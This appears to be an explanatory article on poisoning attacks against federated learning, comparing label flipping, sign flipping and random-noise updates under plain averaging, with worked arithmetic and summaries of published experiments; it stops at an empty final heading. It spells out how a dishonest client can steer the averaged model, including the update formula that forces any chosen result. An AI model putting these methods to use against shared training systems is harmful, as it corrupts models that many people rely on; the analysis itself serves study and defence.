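# Label flipping and Byzantine attacks on federated learning: which lower accuracy most, and why

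## What can a dishonest participant in federated learning change?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with many owners, such as phone users, hospitals or banks. Each participant trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the result to a central server, which combines the results into a new version of the shared model. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the name. McMahan and colleagues were thinking of phones, where the photos people take and the words they type make good training data but are often too private or too bulky to collect in one place. Google has since used the method for word prediction on its Gboard keyboard, and Apple for speech recognition in Siri.

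Participants in federated learning are usually called clients. Their data never reach the server, so its operator cannot check whether the labels are right, or even whether a client did any training. A dishonest client can therefore corrupt its own data and then train as normal, or it can send the server a false result. How much damage either does depends on what happens in a round of training.

### One round of training

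*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) divides a round of training into five steps. The server selects some clients, then sends them the current model and a training program. Each client runs the program on its own data to compute an update, which is a proposed change to the model. The server combines the clients' updates into one, then applies the combined update to the shared model.

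A phone-based system typically selects 50 to 5,000 devices per round from a population of a million or more, and trains for 500 to 10,000 rounds, so a dishonest phone may be selected only once or never. When the clients are organisations, such as banks, there are usually 2 to 100 of them and the same ones can take part throughout, so a dishonest bank could act in every round.

The server's formula for combining the updates is its aggregation rule, and the simplest rule is plain averaging. Suppose n clients take part in a round. Write w for the model that the server sends out (a long list of numbers, the model's parameters) and u₁, u₂, …, uₙ for the updates that come back. Then

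new model = w + (1/n) × (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)

McMahan and colleagues weight each update by the number of training examples behind it, so a client with twice as much data gets twice the weight. Equal weights make the arithmetic simpler, and *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 15 attacks and 17 defences, also uses them.

Now suppose that f of the n clients are dishonest. The same formula splits into two parts:

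new model = w + ((n − f)/n) × (average honest update) + (f/n) × (average dishonest update)

If 5 of 50 clients are dishonest, f/n is 0.1, and the honest part of the step shrinks to nine tenths of its length even if the dishonest clients send only zeros. Any further effect depends on what they send. The weight f/n does not depend on the size of an update, and plain averaging does not limit that size. A client whose update is a hundred times larger than usual therefore moves the model as far as a hundred ordinary clients whose updates all point in the same direction. Robust aggregation, a family of rules that limit the influence of abnormal updates, exists largely for this reason.

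The contents of an update depend on the training method. In FedSGD (federated stochastic gradient descent), each client computes a single gradient, the direction in which a small change to the model would raise the error on that client's data fastest. The server averages the gradients and moves the model a small step in the direction opposite to the average. For FedSGD, u in the formula above is the client's gradient g multiplied by −η, where η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the length of the step.

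McMahan and colleagues pointed out that the server would get the same model if every client took this step itself and the server averaged the resulting models. A client can then also take many steps before it reports back. This method is called FedAvg (federated averaging), and u is now the difference between the client's trained model and the model it received. A client with 600 examples that goes through them 20 times in batches of 50 takes 20 × 600/50 = 240 steps in one round, where FedSGD takes one. McMahan and colleagues designed FedAvg to reduce communication, and in their 2016 experiments it needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than FedSGD. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya et al., 2025) still describes it as the most widely used method.

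Papers on attacks also often mention FedOpt, which is FedAvg with an extra learning rate at the server. The server multiplies the averaged difference by this rate before applying it. Zhang and colleagues set the rate to 1. With equal weights, this gives exactly the FedAvg model, because adding the average difference to the old model yields the average of the new models. They also report that some data poisoning studies that claim to use FedAvg actually use FedOpt with this setting, judging by their algorithms or code. Confusing the two is harmless for most purposes, but confusing either with FedSGD is not, because under FedAvg a wrong label can influence hundreds of local steps before the server receives anything.

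### Where the attacks enter

All the attacks enter at the third step, when the client computes its update. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, write the computation as

u = A(D, w) − w

where D is the client's dataset, w the model it received and A the training program. A dishonest client can tamper with D before the program runs, or with u afterwards.

Tampering with D is data poisoning, and label flipping is the version that changes only the labels. With handwritten digits, one common scheme reverses the order of the labels, so every 0 is labeled 9, every 1 is labeled 8, and so on. Other schemes choose a wrong label at random or relabel one class as another. The training software still runs as intended, so it computes the update correctly, but from mislabeled data.

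Tampering with u is model poisoning. A random attack replaces the update with noise, usually drawn from a Gaussian distribution. A directed attack pushes the model in a direction chosen to raise its error. In the simplest directed attack, sign flipping, the client computes an ordinary gradient g and sends −λg, where λ is positive. The server then takes a step that makes the model worse on that client's data.

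Shejwalkar and colleagues note that an attacker can flip labels by altering only the data on a device, without knowing anything about the model. To alter the update, the attacker has to get inside the training software, for example by breaking the security of the phone's operating system. The researchers argue that this is difficult enough that an attacker could realistically control far fewer clients this way.

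Random noise and sign flipping require no knowledge of the other clients. Several of the more elaborate directed attacks do, because they calculate the false update from the honest ones. Zhang and colleagues classify these separately, as attacks that depend on eavesdropping or collusion. In the basic version of label flipping, the attacker changes the labels once, before training starts, and cannot adapt them to what the model later learns, whereas a model-poisoning client can create a new false update in every round for which the server selects it.

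Model poisoning can do anything that data poisoning can. Suppose flipped labels turn the dataset D into D′. The client's update is then A(D′, w) − w. A client that controls its own update can compute and send this quantity without altering its real data, and the server will receive the same numbers either way. *Mitigating Sybil Attacks on Differential Privacy based Federated Learning* (2020) treats data poisoning as a special case of model poisoning and suggests that defences against model poisoning may also work against data poisoning.

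Poisoned data cannot produce every update that a client could write directly, because the data have to pass through the training program, which limits what updates they can produce. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the example of the function max(x, y), which returns the larger of two numbers. Its gradient with respect to either number is always 0 or 1, so no choice of data will produce a gradient of 7, but a client that writes its own update can send 7.

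With the same clients and the same knowledge, the best possible model-poisoning attack therefore lowers accuracy at least as much as the best possible data-poisoning attack. This does not rank particular attacks, and a client that sends weak noise could easily do less harm than one that flips its labels. The comparison also assumes equal numbers of dishonest clients, which is doubtful if labels are much easier to corrupt than software.

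Papers on the subject often call a dishonest client Byzantine, a term from distributed computing for a component that may output anything, through a fault or through malice. Shejwalkar and colleagues observe that the cause makes no difference to the server, since a broken phone and a hostile one can send the same numbers. Strictly speaking, a client with flipped labels is Byzantine too, but most papers use "Byzantine attack" only for untargeted model poisoning. In that kind of attack, as *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) stresses, the update need not correspond to any ordinary local training. But *Towards Attack-tolerant Federated Learning via Critical Parameter Analysis* (2023) classifies label flipping as model poisoning, along with Gaussian noise.

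### What overall accuracy can hide

An untargeted attack is meant to lower accuracy on all inputs, while a targeted attack is meant to cause only errors the attacker has chosen. Avent and colleagues describe the two as ends of a continuum. For example, an attack meant to ruin the model for everyone except a small group of users looks much like a targeted one.

Label flipping can be untargeted, such as reversing all ten digit labels, or targeted, such as relabelling every 7 as a 1. The difference matters when reading published results because Zhang and colleagues' benchmark compares targeted label flipping with model-poisoning attacks that are mostly untargeted.

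Overall accuracy is a poor measure of targeted damage. Suppose a model recognises ten equally common classes, each with 90% accuracy. If an attack reduces accuracy on one class to 0%, overall accuracy falls by 9 points, to (9 × 90 + 0)/10 = 81%. An untargeted attack that lowered every class to 81% would produce the same figure, but it would make the model somewhat worse at everything rather than useless for one class. The loss of a class is harder to notice when there are more classes. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of photographs in 100 classes of equal size, losing one class from the same starting point would lower overall accuracy by 0.9 points.

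A backdoor is a targeted attack that makes the model misclassify inputs with a particular feature, such as a small mark added to a picture, while it handles everything else normally. Avent and colleagues give the example of a model that labels green cars as birds. The attacker wants ordinary accuracy to stay high to avoid suspicion, so researchers measure success by the share of inputs with the feature that the model gets wrong. A comparison by lost accuracy has to leave out backdoors, because even one that worked perfectly would barely lower accuracy.

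### When two attacks are comparable

The standard measure of untargeted damage is attack impact, which is accuracy without the attack minus accuracy under it, in percentage points. If a model reaches 85% accuracy without the attack and 78% under it, the impact is 7 points.

Researchers can choose which accuracy to use. Shejwalkar and colleagues use the best accuracy that the model reaches in any round, both with and without the attack. A model that rises to 80% and then collapses to 10% is therefore recorded as 80%. Using the accuracy at the end of training would capture the collapse. The measure also requires a clean run for comparison, which researchers have in a simulation but the operator of a real system does not. An operator whose model stops at 80% may well conclude that 80% is the best it could do.

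Comparing the impact of two attacks is fair only if the model, the task, the share of dishonest clients, the distribution of data among clients, the aggregation rule and the strength of the attack are the same. Zhang and colleagues complain that earlier evaluations often used inconsistent settings, which is a good reason not to compare figures from different papers as if they came from one experiment.

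If f of the n clients are dishonest, their share, f/n, enters the averaging formula directly. Shejwalkar and colleagues found in 2021 that studies of untargeted attacks usually assumed shares between 20% and 50%, which they considered far too high for real systems. One set of tests by Zhang and colleagues in 2025 still went as high as 48%, with 5, 10 and then 24 of 50 clients dishonest. The aggregation rule also matters because it determines whether a very large or very unusual update counts in full, in part or not at all.

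Client data are IID (independent and identically distributed) if they look as though someone had shuffled all the examples and dealt them out at random. McMahan and colleagues let F(w) be the model's average error on all the data and Fₖ(w) its average error on client k's data. Under IID data the expected value of Fₖ(w) is F(w), so every client is, on average, working on the same problem. With heterogeneous, or non-IID, data this equality need not hold, and Fₖ may be an arbitrarily bad approximation to F. Clients can differ in which labels they hold, what their examples look like, or how many examples they have.

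When data are heterogeneous, honest clients send different updates. A client that holds only images of the digits 3 and 8 will send an update that suits those digits, and it may differ from the other updates as much as a poisoned one would. Heterogeneity can also lower accuracy without an attacker, so measuring an attack's effect requires dividing the data the same way in the clean and attacked runs.

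The label "non-IID" covers many ways of dividing data among clients. Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence*, point out that most of the popular test datasets were not made for federated learning, so researchers have to split them up themselves. Some give each client just two of the ten digits. Zhang and colleagues draw each client's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of generating random proportions, with a setting that controls how uneven the mixes are. FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, comes already divided by writer. Attacks tested on different splits are therefore tested under different conditions.

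Strength is the hardest of the four to equalise. For sign flipping it is the multiplier λ, and for random noise it is the variance, which determines how large the noise tends to be. Papers also define "Gaussian noise" differently. Zhang and colleagues centre theirs on zero and choose the variance, while *Towards Attack-tolerant Federated Learning via Critical Parameter Analysis* describes noise with the same distribution as the client's own model before the attack. For label flipping, strength is mainly the number of wrong labels, and there is no obvious way to convert that number into an equivalent variance. A client with a fixed dataset can flip at most all its labels, but the experimenter can make the noise as large as they like. If noise lowers accuracy more than label flipping in a test with plain averaging, the result may therefore reflect little besides the size of the noise.

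## How much does label flipping lower accuracy, and what limits it?

A client that flips labels has to decide which wrong labels to write down. The choice matters because false labels do the most damage when they agree with one another. Suppose there are C classes, numbered from 0 to C − 1, and an example's true label is y. There are four main schemes:

- In fixed reversal, y becomes C − 1 − y. With two classes the rule is 1 − y, so each class takes the other's label.
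- In random relabelling, the attacker draws the new label uniformly from all C classes. The draw will sometimes return the true label, so some researchers draw only from the C − 1 wrong ones.
- In source-to-target flipping, every example of one class gets the label of one other class, and all other examples keep their labels.
- In least-likely relabelling, the attacker runs a trained model on each example and writes down the class that the model considers least probable. The other schemes need no model at all.

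### The limit with two classes

The simplest case is a model that chooses between two classes, trained by clients whose data all look alike. For each example the model computes a score z, known as the logit, and converts it into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Let p be the probability that the model gives to the true class. Cross-entropy, the usual measure of error in training, is −ln p if the label is true and −ln(1 − p) if an attacker has flipped it. The gradients with respect to z are then

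true label: p − 1

flipped label: p

Training moves z against the gradient, so a true label pushes z up with strength 1 − p and a flipped label pushes it down with strength p. If a share q of the labels is flipped, the average gradient is

(1 − q)(p − 1) + qp = p − (1 − q)

This is zero at p = 1 − q, where training settles. With q = 0.2, the model gives the true class a probability of 0.8. It is less confident than a model trained on clean data, but it still picks the right class, so the attack impact is zero even though a fifth of the labels are wrong. The prediction changes only when p falls below 0.5, which requires more than half the labels to be flipped.

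Flipped labels pull harder relative to true ones as training goes on. When p, the probability the model gives the true label, is 0.5, a true label and a flipped one pull equally hard. At p = 0.95, the flipped label pulls with strength 0.95 and the true one with only 0.05, because the model has little left to learn from an example it already gets right. If 20% of the labels are flipped, their combined pull is 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19, against 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 for the true labels. The flipped labels therefore lower p, but only to 0.8, where both pulls equal 0.16.

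However wrong a label is, the gradient of its loss with respect to z has a magnitude of at most 1. The gradient with respect to the model's parameters also depends on the input, such as the pixels of a picture, but label flipping doesn't change the input. A client can exceed this limit by scaling up its label-flipped update before sending it, but that is model poisoning.

The result carries over to federated learning if the clients have equal amounts of similar data. Then q is the share of dishonest clients times the share of labels that each of them flips, so 20% of clients flipping all their labels gives the same q as 40% flipping half. The argument is exact under FedSGD, because the average of the clients' gradients is the gradient on their pooled data, and approximate under FedAvg. If the server weights clients by the size of their datasets, a dishonest client can also raise q by enlarging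 its dataset.

### More than two classes

With more classes, the model has one score per class. The gradient for each score is the model's probability for that class, minus 1 if the example has that label (Perifanis and Pavlidis, 2026, *Federated Art Chase*). Averaged over many similar examples, the gradient is zero when the model's probabilities equal each label's share of the examples. The model therefore learns to reproduce the mix of labels in those examples, and predicts the most common label.

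False labels lower accuracy more when they agree. With ten classes and q = 0.6, fixed reversal leaves 40% of a class's examples with the true label and gives the other 60% the same false label, so the model gets the class wrong. Under random relabelling, a tenth of the redrawn labels are true by chance, so the true label has a share of 40% + 6% = 46%, while each of the other nine labels has 6%. The model still gets the class right by a wide margin.

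The table gives the share of a class's labels that the attacker must replace before the true label loses its lead.

| Scheme | Share needed with C classes | With ten classes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reversal | 1/2 | 50% |
| Source to target | 1/2 of the source class | 50% |
| Random, wrong labels only | (C − 1)/C | 90% |
| Random, all labels | 1 | 100% |
| Least likely label | 1/2 to (C − 1)/C | 50% to 90% |

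The least-likely scheme has a range because its effect depends on whether similar examples get the same false label. Choosing the least likely label barely increases how strongly each example pulls the model towards the false class. If the model gives the true class a probability of 0.95, the nine wrong classes share the remaining 0.05, so any wrong label already pulls with a strength of at least 0.95, and the least likely label can raise that to at most 1.

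The schemes also differ in how much they can lower accuracy when they succeed. Reversing every label can bring accuracy close to zero, because the model learns to predict the reversed labels. With ten equal classes, fully random labels reduce accuracy to chance, about 10%. A source-to-target flip mainly damages one of the ten classes, which accounts for at most 10 points of overall accuracy.

### Where the majority argument fails

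When clients hold different data, label flipping can succeed even if most clients are honest, because the model learns the label that most similar examples carry. Suppose two of ten clients hold 80% of all the 7s and relabel them as 1s. Only 20% of the clients are dishonest, but the model will learn to read 7s as 1s because 80% of the 7s are now labeled 1. Conversely, half the clients can be dishonest without changing what the model predicts if they hold few examples of the class they are attacking.

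Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Honest Score Client Selection Scheme*, tested label flipping on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Five of their 20 clients relabelled 5s as 8s, and the server used one of four robust rules. When every client had the same mix of digits, the models recognised 53% to 60% of the 5s, close to the 60% recognised without an attack. When groups of clients specialised in different digits, and all five attackers belonged to one group, the figure fell to between 0% and 2%. Accuracy on 9s, which nobody had relabelled, also fell to 0% under three of the four rules. Li and colleagues did not test the specialised clients without an attack, so it is unclear how much of the loss the flipped labels caused.

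If a model fits the data poorly, its predictions are also easier to flip, because its margin is smaller. Suppose that among pictures the model cannot tell apart, a share d are dogs and the rest are cats. If attackers relabel a share q of the dogs as cats, the share labelled "dog" falls to d(1 − q), and the model still predicts "dog" only while this is above one half. For d = 1 the attackers need to flip 50% of the dog labels, as before. For d = 0.8 they need 37.5%, and for d = 0.6 about 17%. Flipping a minority of labels can therefore lower accuracy somewhat even when all clients have identical data, because it changes predictions where the model was already uncertain.

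Each local step is bounded, but a FedAvg update adds up many steps, so long local training can produce a large update. In a linear model, whose score z is a weighted sum of the inputs, averaging the clients' models also averages their scores. Suppose local training takes the honest 80% of clients to z = 4 on an example whose correct score is positive, and the dishonest 20% to z = −4. The average is 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 4 = 2.4, and the shared model is right. If the dishonest clients' models instead reach z = −20, the average is 3.2 − 4 = −0.8, and the shared model is wrong. The outcome therefore depends on how far training moves each group's scores as well as on how many clients are in each group. It is even harder to predict in a neural network, because averaging the parameters of two networks does not average their scores.

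Finally, the server often selects only a few clients per round, so a group that is a minority overall will sometimes, by chance, be a majority of those selected.

### Flipping a single class

Perifanis and Pavlidis provide the clearest test of the majority threshold, in an experiment they prepared for a summer school in October 2026. Their model had already learned to recognise ten kinds of simple drawing. Ten clients then trained only its last layer for 50 rounds of FedAvg, and the dishonest clients relabelled all their circles as donuts. The clients held very different numbers of circles, and the researchers chose the dishonest ones at random, so the share of clients that were dishonest differed from the share of circles that were flipped.

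| Dishonest clients | Their weight in the average | Circle labels flipped | Circles misread as donuts | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0% | 0.6% | 97.62% |
| 1 of 10 | 9.8% | 2.2% | 0.6% | 97.64% |
| 5 of 10 | 50.1% | 21.4% | 0.6% | 97.68% |
| 3 of 10 | 34.3% | 64.3% | 12.6% | 96.48% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 100% | 97.8% | 87.92% |

Five dishonest clients with half the weight in the average had no effect because they held only about a fifth of the circles, while three clients with less weight did some harm because they held most of the circles. When every circle label was false, the model misclassified almost all circles, and overall accuracy fell by 9.7 points, close to the maximum possible drop of 10.

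In the row for three clients, 64.3% of the circle labels were flipped, so the model should eventually give "circle" a probability of about 0.36 and misread most circles, but it misread only 12.6%. This is probably partly because the model needed more time. It began the experiment already able to recognize circles, and its error rate was still rising, from 11.8% at round 40 to 12.6% at round 50. The original model had also found the clients' drawings especially difficult, whereas most of the test circles had been in its training data. Perifanis and Pavlidis suggest that this may have made the test circles harder to flip. Each row also comes from a single run, so small differences between rows mean little.

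Attackers with a minority of clients did much better in an older, widely cited study, *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues, 2020). The study divided CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, at random among 50 clients. The server selected five clients in each of 200 rounds, and the dishonest ones relabelled dogs as cats. The model recognised about 69% of the dogs without an attack, 19.7% when 30% of the clients were dishonest, and none when 40% were.

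Overall accuracy hardly reflects the damage. With 40% dishonest clients, it fell by 3.9 points, from 78.3% to 74.4%. Losing 69% of one class in ten should lower overall accuracy by 6.9 points, so improvements in the other classes must have offset 3 points of the loss. Most of the improvement was probably in cats, since a model that labels more images as cats will also label more real cats correctly. Tolpegin and colleagues measured both effects in a milder attack, with their default of 10% dishonest clients. Accuracy fell by 6.12 points on dogs, rose by 3.00 points on cats and barely changed on the other eight classes, which works out to an overall loss of about 0.3 points.

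Random selection partly explains why 40% of the clients sufficed. If 20 of 50 clients are dishonest and the server picks five, at least three of the five will be dishonest in about 31% of rounds. Another reason is that the model fits CIFAR-10 imperfectly. By the formula above, flipping 40% of the dog labels is enough to change the prediction for every picture whose honest share d is below 83%. But these doubtful pictures cannot be the whole explanation, because clearly distinct classes were vulnerable too. Unattacked models mistook only 16 of 1,000 airplanes for birds, compared with 200 of 1,000 dogs for cats, yet accuracy on airplanes fell by 73 percentage points when 40% of the clients relabelled airplanes as birds.

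Tolpegin and colleagues took this as evidence that the classes a model already confuses are not necessarily the best targets. The comparison is slightly unfair because accuracy on dogs started at 69%, so it could not fall by more than 69 points.

The damage also disappeared quickly when the flipping stopped. When dishonest clients took part only in the first 75 rounds, the final model was about as good as one trained without an attack, although a few CIFAR-10 runs needed an extra 50 to 100 rounds to recover. The two-class formula suggests that honest clients correct a badly misled model much faster than they improve a good one, because each true label pulls with strength 0.9 once p has fallen to 0.1.

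The end of training therefore mattered most. Accuracy on the attacked class was on average 12 points lower on CIFAR-10 when at least one dishonest client took part in the final round than when none did, and 24 points lower on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. Some of the damage reported in this study depends on which clients happened to be selected for the final round.

### Flipping every class

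Attacks on all classes at once can lower overall accuracy far more. In *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening*, Shrestha and Joshi (2026) tested such an attack under plain averaging. They gave 50 clients uneven mixes of MNIST digits and had ten of them (20%) add one to every label, so that 0 became 1 and 9 became 0. Like reversal, this gives each class a single false label. The server selected ten clients per round for 100 rounds. The final model was 98.6% accurate without the attack and averaged 72.8% with it, a drop of 25.8 points.

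Accuracy varied widely across Shrestha and Joshi's five runs, with a standard deviation of 32.8 points. If four runs had finished near 98%, the average would have been at least 78% whatever happened in the fifth, so at least two runs must have finished well below that. The attack seems to wreck the model in some runs rather than reliably lowering accuracy by 26 points.

Uneven data are a more likely cause of this result than bad luck in selection, since one or two dishonest clients could hold most of the examples of some digit in a given round. If everyone's data were alike, the dishonest 20% of clients could form a majority only when chance selected unusually many of them. This is too rare to explain the result. With ten dishonest clients among 50, half or more of the ten selected will be dishonest in only about two rounds out of 100. But when Shrestha and Joshi made the data even more uneven,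 the attacked model did slightly better, averaging 79.6%. The spread was again so wide (17 points) that the difference may be chance. They did not test the attack on evenly shuffled data, which would have shown whether the unevenness was responsible.

*Robust Federated Learning for execution time-based device model identification under label-flipping attack* (Sánchez Sánchez, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues, 2021) found a sharp threshold instead. Its model identified four versions of the Raspberry Pi, a small computer, from the time each took to run a function. Five organisations trained the model together, and some of them owned only one or two of the four versions. The researchers corrupted one, two or three organisations, replacing 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of their labels with random wrong ones. Under plain averaging, accuracy stayed above 90% as long as the corrupted organisations flipped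 no more than half of their labels. At 75%, it fell to between 20% and 40% with a single corrupted organisation, and in the worst cases it was close to zero.

If the organisations had held equal amounts of similar data, none of these attacks should have worked. Even if three of the five organisations flipped every label, the true label would keep a 40% share, against 20% for each of the three wrong ones. The threshold is easier to explain for a version that only corrupted organisations own. With four classes and random wrong labels, flipping half the labels leaves the true label with 50% and each wrong label with about 17%. Flipping 75% leaves all four tied at 25%, as the (C − 1)/C rule predicts.

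However, data ownership does not easily explain how far accuracy fell. One organisation that stayed honest in every test had enough data to identify two of the four versions alone, and those two made up about 69% of the test examples. A single corrupted organisation should have struggled to push accuracy far below that level, unless it also held most of the data on those versions. Long local training may have helped the corrupted organisation, since each one trained on its whole dataset, averaging several hundred thousand examples, in every round before the server combined the models.

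*An Empirical Analysis of Federated Learning Models Subject to Label-Flipping Adversarial Attack* (Bhatnagar, Chattanathan and colleagues, 2024) tested more directly whether the total share of flipped labels is all that matters. Bhatnagar and colleagues shuffled MNIST among 10 or 100 clients and trained seven types of model. They varied both the share of clients that were dishonest and the share of labels each dishonest client flipped, in each case from 10% to 100%. For example, 8% of all labels are false whether 40% of the clients flip 20% of their labels or 20% of the clients flip 40%. Under the pooled argument, these two attacks should do equal damage.

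Bhatnagar and colleagues compared attacks in which a few clients flip many labels with attacks in which many clients flip a few labels each. The two did equal harm to a support vector classifier, which separates classes with the widest possible margin. For logistic regression, a simple linear model, a few clients flipping many labels did more harm. Many clients flipping a few labels each did more harm to a multilayer perceptron, a basic neural network, and to a lesser extent to a convolutional network, the kind normally used for images. All the clients had similar data, so differences in their data cannot be the reason. The study trained for only ten rounds and compensated with more local training in each, which gave the clients' models plenty of time to drift apart before they were averaged. It reported the accuracies under attack as graphs rather than figures, so it is better evidence that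 the type of model matters than of how many points an attack lowers accuracy.

The number of clients changed accuracy even without an attack. The convolutional network's accuracy fell from 98.9% with 10 clients to 94.2% with 100, and that of a random forest, which combines many decision trees, fell from 84.3% to 70.9%. An attack on a system with 100 clients should therefore be compared with a run that has 100 clients and no attack. The study's two tree-based models also combined clients' results differently, so they provide little evidence about plain averaging.

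The same caution applies to a small study from September 2026. In *BRFID*, Muallem, Kausar and colleagues (2026) trained random forests to detect attacks on computer networks. One of three clients reversed 20%, 40% or 60% of its labels (attack or harmless), and the accuracy of the combined model never fell below 99.94%. The server pooled 100 decision trees from each client and let them vote, so the 100 trees from the client with reversed labels could not outvote the other 200 when those agreed. No averaging took place, although one caption describes the method as FedAvg. Muallem and colleagues expect an averaged model to lose more accuracy, but they have not yet tested this.

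Muallem and colleagues' results for the dishonest client's own trees are a better check on the threshold, because the honest clients had no influence on those trees. As expected, a minority of false labels did little harm: the trees were 99.8% accurate with 20% of the labels reversed and 97.7% accurate with 40%. With 60% reversed, they should have been wrong more often than right, but they were still 84.3% accurate. Muallem and colleagues do not explain why, and the figure comes from a single run.

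## Why does a wrong direction do more damage than random noise under plain averaging?

The training program limits how much each flipped label can change a client's update, but a client that writes its own update has no such limit. It could send an update of all zeros, a sign-flipped gradient −λg, or random noise. In the random attack, also called the Gaussian attack, the noise consists of independent numbers with mean zero and standard deviation σ.

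Suppose 20 clients take part in a round of FedSGD and four of them are dishonest. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume every honest client computes the same gradient g, which has length 1. (The length of an update is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.) If all 20 clients were honest, the average would be g. If the four dishonest clients send zeros, the average is 16/20 × g = 0.8g. The model still moves in the right direction, but its step is 20% shorter, and the server could compensate by raising its learning rate by 25%.

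A client that sends nothing may have the same effect. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, assume that the server counts a missing update as zero. In *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2017), every working machine is expected to reply, so any machine that doesn't must be faulty. A server can avoid the slowdown by dividing by the number of updates it received rather than the number of clients.

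### One client can choose the average

Blanchard and colleagues proved that a single dishonest client can make plain averaging produce any result at all. Their proof covers every linear rule, meaning every rule of the form

result = a₁g₁ + a₂g₂ + … + aₙgₙ

where g₁ to gₙ are the clients' gradients and the weights a₁ to aₙ are fixed and not zero. Suppose client n is dishonest and wants the result to be U. It sends

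gₙ = (U − a₁g₁ − … − aₙ₋₁gₙ₋₁)/aₙ

The server multiplies this by aₙ, the honest terms cancel, and U is left.

With equal weights and one dishonest client among 20, that client can make the server's average equal any vector U by sending 20U − 19g, where g is the average honest gradient. To reverse the honest gradient, it sends −39g, and the server computes (19g − 39g)/20 = −g. Weighting clients by dataset size does not prevent this, because a client with a small weight can send a larger update. Giving the dishonest client a weight of zero would prevent it, but as Blanchard and colleagues point out, the server would first have to identify that client.

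The proof assumes that the dishonest client knows what everyone else will send and that nothing limits the size of its update. The second assumption is essential, but the first matters less. A client that knows nothing about the others can send 20U, which makes the average U + 0.95g. If U is much longer than g, the honest part has little effect on the average.

The result concerns the worst a client could do. In the conference version, *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017), Blanchard and colleagues also list software bugs and biased local data among the causes of Byzantine failures. A bug is unlikely to produce exactly 20U − 19g. The proof is therefore little help in predicting how much damage a particular false update will do, or in explaining why −10g should be worse than noise of length 10.

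### Sign flipping and the point of reversal

If the four dishonest clients each send −λg, the average is

(16g − 4λg)/20 = ((16 − 4λ)/20) × g

The averaged update is 0.6g for λ = 1, zero for λ = 4 and −1.2g for λ = 10. The model stops moving at λ = 4, and at higher values it moves in the direction that raises its error.

With n clients, of whom f are dishonest, the average is ((n − f) − fλ)/n times g. It changes sign when fλ exceeds n − f, so the threshold is

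λ = (n − f)/f

which is the number of honest clients per dishonest one. The threshold is 1 when half the clients are dishonest, 9 when a tenth are and 99 when one in a hundred is.

Below the threshold, sign flipping may do little lasting harm. With λ = 1, the model moves at 60% of its normal speed, so it needs about 1.7 times as many rounds to get equally far. The measured impact of the attack will therefore be large if the experiment stops early, but may almost disappear if it runs long enough. Above the threshold, more rounds make the model worse.

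This relies on all clients having similar data. In general, sign flipping makes the server minimise the honest clients' total error minus λ times the dishonest clients' total error. If the same model is best for everyone, a small λ does not change which model minimises this difference, but with heterogeneous data it does.

Suppose the model is a single number, and each client's error grows with the square of the model's distance from the value that best fits that client's data. This value is 0 for the 16 honest clients and 1 for the four dishonest ones. If all 20 sent their true gradients, training would settle at 0.2. If the dishonest clients instead multiply their gradients by −λ, then with λ = 1 the average gradient is proportional to 16w − 4(w − 1), which is zero at w = −1/3. The model settles on the opposite side of 0 from the value that fits the dishonest clients' data. With λ = 2 it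 settles at −1, and with λ = 3 at −3. The damage in this case is permanent and begins well before λ reaches 4.

### Most random noise misses

For a given σ, the length of a random noise vector grows with the number of parameters in the model. If a model has d parameters and the squares of the noise entries average σ², the vector's length is about σ√d. For d = 60,000, roughly the size of LeNet-5, the small network that Zhang and colleagues train on MNIST, √d is about 245. Noise with σ = 0.004 then has a length of about 1, the same as g, and noise with σ = 1 is about 245 times as long as g. *Improving (α,f)-Byzantine Resilience in Federated Learning via Layerwise aggregation and cosine distance* (García-Márquez, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues, 2025) uses an image network in which one layer has 1.6 million parameters. For that layer alone, noise with σ = 1 has a length of about 1,265.

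For a fair comparison with sign flipping, the noise and the flipped update should have the same length. Suppose each of the four dishonest clients sends independent noise of length 1. The four vectors point in unrelated directions and partly cancel, so their sum has a length of about √4 = 2 rather than 4. After dividing by 20, the server's average is 0.8g plus noise of length about 0.1, which is barely worse than if the four clients had sent zeros. With noise of length 10, the average is 0.8g plus noise of length about 1.0.

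In that last case, the noise is longer than the honest part, yet the average still contains the full 0.8g because random noise in many dimensions is almost perpendicular to any direction chosen beforehand, including g. Sign flipping at the same length gives an average of −1.2g.

The cosine of the angle between the noise and g gives the fraction of the noise's length that lies along g. It is 1 if the two point the same way, −1 if they are opposite and 0 if they are perpendicular. In d dimensions, we can choose d directions at right angles to one another, with g as one of them. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squares of the noise's cosines with these directions add up to 1. The noise is equally likely to point in any direction, so each square averages 1/d, and a typical cosine is about 1/√d, which is 0.7 in two dimensions and 0.004 in 60,000.

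Noise of length 1.0 in the average therefore pushes the model only about 0.004 along g, and half the time it pushes in the right direction. Each dishonest client would have to send noise of length nearly 2,000 for the typical push along g to match the honest clients' 0.8, whereas a sign-flipped update needs a length of only 4.

Ordinary training is also noisy, because honest clients usually estimate their gradients from small random batches of data. Blanchard and colleagues model these estimates as scattered around the true gradient. Suppose each of the 16 honest estimates misses g by a random error of length 3. In the average, these errors combine to a length of √16 × 3/20 = 0.6. Adding the attackers' noise of length 0.1 raises the total to √(0.6² + 0.1²), or about 0.61. A random attack of the same size as an honest gradient would therefore be very hard to notice in the model's accuracy.

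### Noise cancels over many rounds

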